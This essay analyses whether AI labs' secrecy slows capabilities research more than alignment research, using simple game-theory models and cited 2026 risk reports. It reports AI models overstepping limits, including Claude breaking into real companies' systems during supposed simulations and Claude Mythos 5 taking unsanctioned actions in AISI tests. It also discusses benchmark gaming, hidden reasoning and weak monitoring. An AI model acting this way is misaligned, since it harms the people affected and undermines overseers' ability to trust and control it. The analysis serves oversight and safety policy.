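Some of what labs publish about infrastructure is hard to copy quickly. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) reports on a chip that OpenAI designed for running trained models. A rival that read it would still need to design its own chip and find a factory to make it. OpenAI measured the chip's speed on gpt-oss-120b, a test that other chip makers can also run and that reveals nothing about OpenAI's current models.

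Nearly every lab withholds its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Labs may withhold data because it is commercially valuable or because they fear copyright lawsuits. A Swiss public consortium, which has much less to lose to competitors, released its model's training data along with the weights and training code.

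### Would the labs rather all share?

Suppose five equal labs each have one finding that would save every rival two months, and publishing it would save the lab itself half a month. The findings don't overlap and nothing leaks. In this model, each lab prefers to withhold its finding, although all would progress faster if they all shared. This collective problem can therefore persist even if publishing also speeds up the lab that does it.

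| | The other four publish | The other four withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab publishes** | Saves 8.5 months, lead unchanged | Saves 0.5 months, loses 1.5 months of lead |
| **The lab withholds** | Saves 8 months, gains 1.5 months of lead | Saves nothing, lead unchanged |

Regardless of what the other labs do, publishing saves a lab half a month and shortens its lead by a month and a half. A lab will therefore withhold if it values a month of lead more than a third of a month of progress. If all five labs withhold, each forgoes 8.5 months of progress.

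This is a problem for the labs only if they would rather all publish than all withhold. A lab with a large lead might not. Suppose it has five rivals, its finding would save each of them six months, and each rival's finding would save every other lab half a month. If everyone published, the leader would save 2.5 months and each rival would save eight, so its lead would shrink by 5.5 months.

In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said commercial pressure was preventing labs from sharing some work as openly as before, which he called a shame but understandable. Albergotti took him to be saying that the pullback from open research was holding AI back. Hassabis's own lab was contributing to the loss he described. But he also said slower progress might be a good thing, so he may not have wanted everyone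 to start sharing again.

Staff at other top labs usually tell Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference, because people change jobs so quickly that the research might as well be published. If they are right, secrecy does little harm to the field but also gives their employers little advantage. Labs might withhold research anyway, since they lose little by trying.

OpenAI has cited competition for its secrecy, which is consistent with a collective problem in which each lab withholds research but wishes that everyone would publish. However, its support for open weights doesn't extend to its best models or its training methods. Anthropic's stated policy doesn't fit that explanation, because a company that wants capabilities research to go more slowly has no reason to wish that everyone would publish it. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* takes a similar view of DeepMind. The essay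 predicts that an AI arms race will kill everyone, and it praises DeepMind because the lab seems to have avoided publishing some of its research, though it says this probably hurts DeepMind's own position in the race.

Competing labs share information when it doesn't reduce their lead over each other. Anthropic passes technical signs of distillation campaigns to other AI labs and cloud providers, since an outsider copying their models harms all of them. Labs have more reason to withhold training methods, because a rival that learns one becomes a stronger competitor.

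## Whether alignment research loses more from the same secrecy

Secrecy probably slows capabilities research somewhat, though extra money, chips and staff have hidden the loss. The objection is that alignment research loses about as much. How much each field loses depends largely on four features of the work.

| | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Can more compute replace a missing idea? | Often, within months | Partly, since it pays for wider searches for bad behaviour |
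| Does a score show success? | Usually | Rarely, since a model may have learned to pass the test |
| Does the work need frontier models? | Yes, but the labs doing most of it have their own | Much of it doesn't, but checking a lab's safety claims does |
| How much do labs still publish? | Little about their best models | A good deal, though selectively |

### What compute and scores can do

A lab that lacks a rival's method for saving compute can often buy more compute instead, and alignment researchers can sometimes do the same. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed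 the 9.2 million that were flagged, more than people could have read.

An earlier and much smaller search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, but it skipped some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the skipped transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, only while gathering records that METR, an outside group, had requested. The wide search later found all four, so Anthropic could have caught the fourth at the start by using more compute.

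Capabilities researchers also get better feedback. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's public scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index show a similar doubling of pace.

Nobody can make the same calculation for alignment. As Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Customers usually notice when a lab has gamed a capability benchmark, but a lab that games an alignment benchmark, even by accident, may not find out until a model does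 something harmful.

Good behaviour in today's models doesn't settle the question either. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

### Who needs access to the models

Alignment researchers outside the labs can study the internals of open-weight models, train them to misbehave and read their whole chains of thought. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so many of the results probably carry over to them.

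Some failures are much harder to find from outside. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Ordinary customers can't switch those safeguards off, so they probably wouldn't have seen this behaviour.

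Capabilities researchers in universities also lack access, and they lack the chips to test ideas at full scale. But the labs do most frontier capabilities research themselves, with their own models and chips. In alignment, secrecy also shuts out people whose job is to check the labs' work, and a lab can't replace them by hiring more of its own staff.

### What METR saw in the private report

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or severe undetected misalignment, and that its monitoring and security would probably limit the harm if they did.

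Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

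The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would have overrated one of the safeguards in the argument and could not have discovered the mistake from the report itself. A capabilities researcher who overrates a rival's method usually finds out by trying it.

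This is the clearest known case of secrecy giving outsiders a wrong idea of a lab's safety, but the review was fairly light, and the hidden examples didn't change METR's view that the risk was low. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, so the public learned METR's conclusions about the monitoring, though not the examples behind them.

Outside reviewers have also caught ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its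 own tests of the model. So public information can sometimes make up for a weak company report.

Outsiders have more trouble assessing risk when the evidence about it is also evidence about capabilities. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in its private report and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

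METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. By contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November study, probably because the speed of a lab's research is commercially sensitive. Rival labs may learn such details anyway, but academics who want to check whether METR read the evidence correctly probably can't get them.

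### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work and banning evaluators from working at two labs at once.

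A ban like that would have a downside for safety. Evaluators who work at several labs can compare them and notice when one lacks a safeguard that another uses. Another person told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

The companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. The two sources said that both labs had wanted strict control until at least 5 October,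 though one thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

A week later, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis. This is far more access than any outside capabilities researcher gets. Anthropic granted the access after months of misalignment incidents and public pressure, including a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026). But six people can't do the work of a whole field, and they can't discuss redacted evidence with anyone outside.

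### What labs publish about alignment, and what they don't

The main reason to expect alignment to lose less is that labs publish much more about it than about how they build their models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, lists several admissions from the company's August risk report that a company guarding its image would have left out. Anthropic had exposed its models' chains of thought to grading during training, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. It had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and let unmonitored agents use sensitive resources. All of these admissions are useful to alignment researchers, and none would help a rival build a better model.

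Labs can also publish such work quickly. Hubinger's essay began as a document for Anthropic staff, and a public version came out about a month later, whereas Google DeepMind reportedly holds some strategic papers for six months.

Alignment researchers also rely heavily on capabilities research. RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning, and Anthropic needed a capable model to read millions of transcripts. If secrecy slows the spread of capability methods, it slows alignment research too, which makes the two losses more similar in size.

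But labs keep some safety research private. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that most of its safety work wasn't published and that the company should do more to get it out. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its research on existential risks, but added that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. Two Anthropic researchers said their company didn't publish everything but leaned towards publishing.

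These are a few people's impressions, and *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that lack of time and the routine nature of much of the work probably explain most of what stays private. More worryingly, a lab may not want to publish a problem it can't solve, or a safety technique it has decided is too expensive to use. If so, the missing research would be mostly bad news, and outsiders would get too optimistic a picture even if labs published nine-tenths of their findings. Similarly, self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

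In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft formally agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The agreement doesn't seem to cover methods for dealing with them.

### Running the numbers for both fields

The five-lab model can include both fields, but all its inputs are guesses. For capabilities, suppose as before that labs go from sharing everything to sharing 30%, and that half of progress comes from compute, which secrecy doesn't affect. Capabilities research then slows by 17%.

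Alignment needs an extra term for outside researchers. Suppose that they do as much alignment work as the five labs combined, and that a lab's usable research is

*U* = 1 + *s* × 4 + *q* × 5

*s* is the share of each other's findings that labs can use, and *q* is the fraction of outside work that is still useful when outsiders can't see the labs' models, transcripts and failures. Both are 1 under full openness. Suppose secrecy lowers *q* to 0.5 but *s* only to 0.6, because labs publish more of their alignment work than of their capabilities work. *U* then falls from 10 to 5.9. If λ is 0.5 and a fifth of alignment progress comes from compute, alignment research slows by 19%.

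| Assumption changed | Capabilities slowdown | Alignment slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 19% |
| Compute provides four-fifths of capabilities progress | 7% | 19% |
| Compute provides one-fifth of capabilities progress | 27% | 19% |
| Leaks let labs use 70% of rivals' capability findings | 6% | 19% |
| Labs share only 30% of alignment findings | 17% | 25% |
| Labs share 90% of alignment findings | 17% | 13% |
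| Outside alignment work keeps its full value | 17% | 7% |
| Outside alignment work loses four-fifths of its value | 17% | 27% |

The near-tie in the first row comes from the numbers chosen, so it isn't evidence that the losses are equal. Capabilities research loses more if ideas drive most capabilities progress, if labs publish nearly all their alignment findings, or if outside researchers don't need access to the labs. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's recent models suggests that ideas do drive most of the progress.

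If ideas provide four-fifths of capabilities progress but leaks still let labs use 70% of each other's findings, secrecy slows capabilities research by only 10%. There is decent evidence, including the rapid spread of reasoning models, that capability secrets leak quickly between labs. Alignment findings presumably leak between labs too, but these leaks do little for outside researchers.

In the earlier example, alignment needs nine years under full openness and capabilities research needs ten. With the first row's slowdowns, alignment finishes almost a year ahead. If compute provides four-fifths of capabilities progress, alignment finishes about four months after capabilities. If compute provides one-fifth, alignment finishes more than two and a half years ahead, so secrecy would help by lengthening the one-year lead it has under openness.

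The model includes only delays, but secrecy can also lead people to believe that a system is safer than it is, as it did with Anthropic's monitoring. That mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous system, whereas a delay in capabilities research slows progress.

### Two proposals

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* calls on governments to keep capabilities research controlled but publish the code, training procedures and tests behind their alignment methods. The essay argues that if the United States classified a better method for detecting deception, its rivals would go on building less safe systems, and everyone would face the same risk of losing control. It also recommends that developers disclose alignment failures and that outsiders reproduce safety results before a system goes into use. An independent body, similar to the US standards agency NIST, would decide what counts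 as alignment research.

The essay claims that alignment methods don't help anyone build better products, but RLHF did. It concedes that some methods serve both purposes, and suggests either redacting the details that help capabilities or accepting a small downside. Anthropic's redactions in November show how hard redaction could be, since a rule that let developers redact capability details might have hidden the same evidence.

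Publishing methods would also solve only part of the problem. If the five labs shared all their alignment findings but gave outsiders no better access, alignment's loss in the example would fall from 19% to 11%. If labs instead kept sharing 60% of their findings and gave outsiders full access, it would fall to 7%. This ranking depends on assuming that outsiders do half the work, but it suggests that a policy on publishing also needs to cover access.

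The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which Ajeya Cotra discusses in her July 2026 Planned Obsolescence essay, is a far more radical proposal. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, and would adopt "total research transparency" to make this possible. Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

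Under full transparency, outsiders would no longer have to explain in advance why each question mattered, as METR had to. Researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and the motive to spot violations, could report them as they happened. Companies would also find it much harder to train an AI system to be secretly loyal to them. Cotra acknowledges that companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside audits, which METR works on, but warns that anything less than full transparency makes it harder to know whether we can trust AI systems.

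Total transparency would remove the loss from secrecy in both fields. In the first row of the example, capabilities research would then run about 20% faster than under secrecy. The proposal therefore relies on the treaty to keep the extra speed from making things worse, by letting governments ban work they consider dangerous.

By September, Cotra was making the narrower argument that evidence about risk should be public. She thinks auditing is valuable but worries that people are discussing it before anyone knows what auditors should check. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and researchers can't develop such standards if they have to rely on the private judgement of a few people. This argument holds even if secrecy slows both fields equally, because auditors can't check a company's claims properly until other researchers have seen enough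 evidence to agree on what counts as safe.
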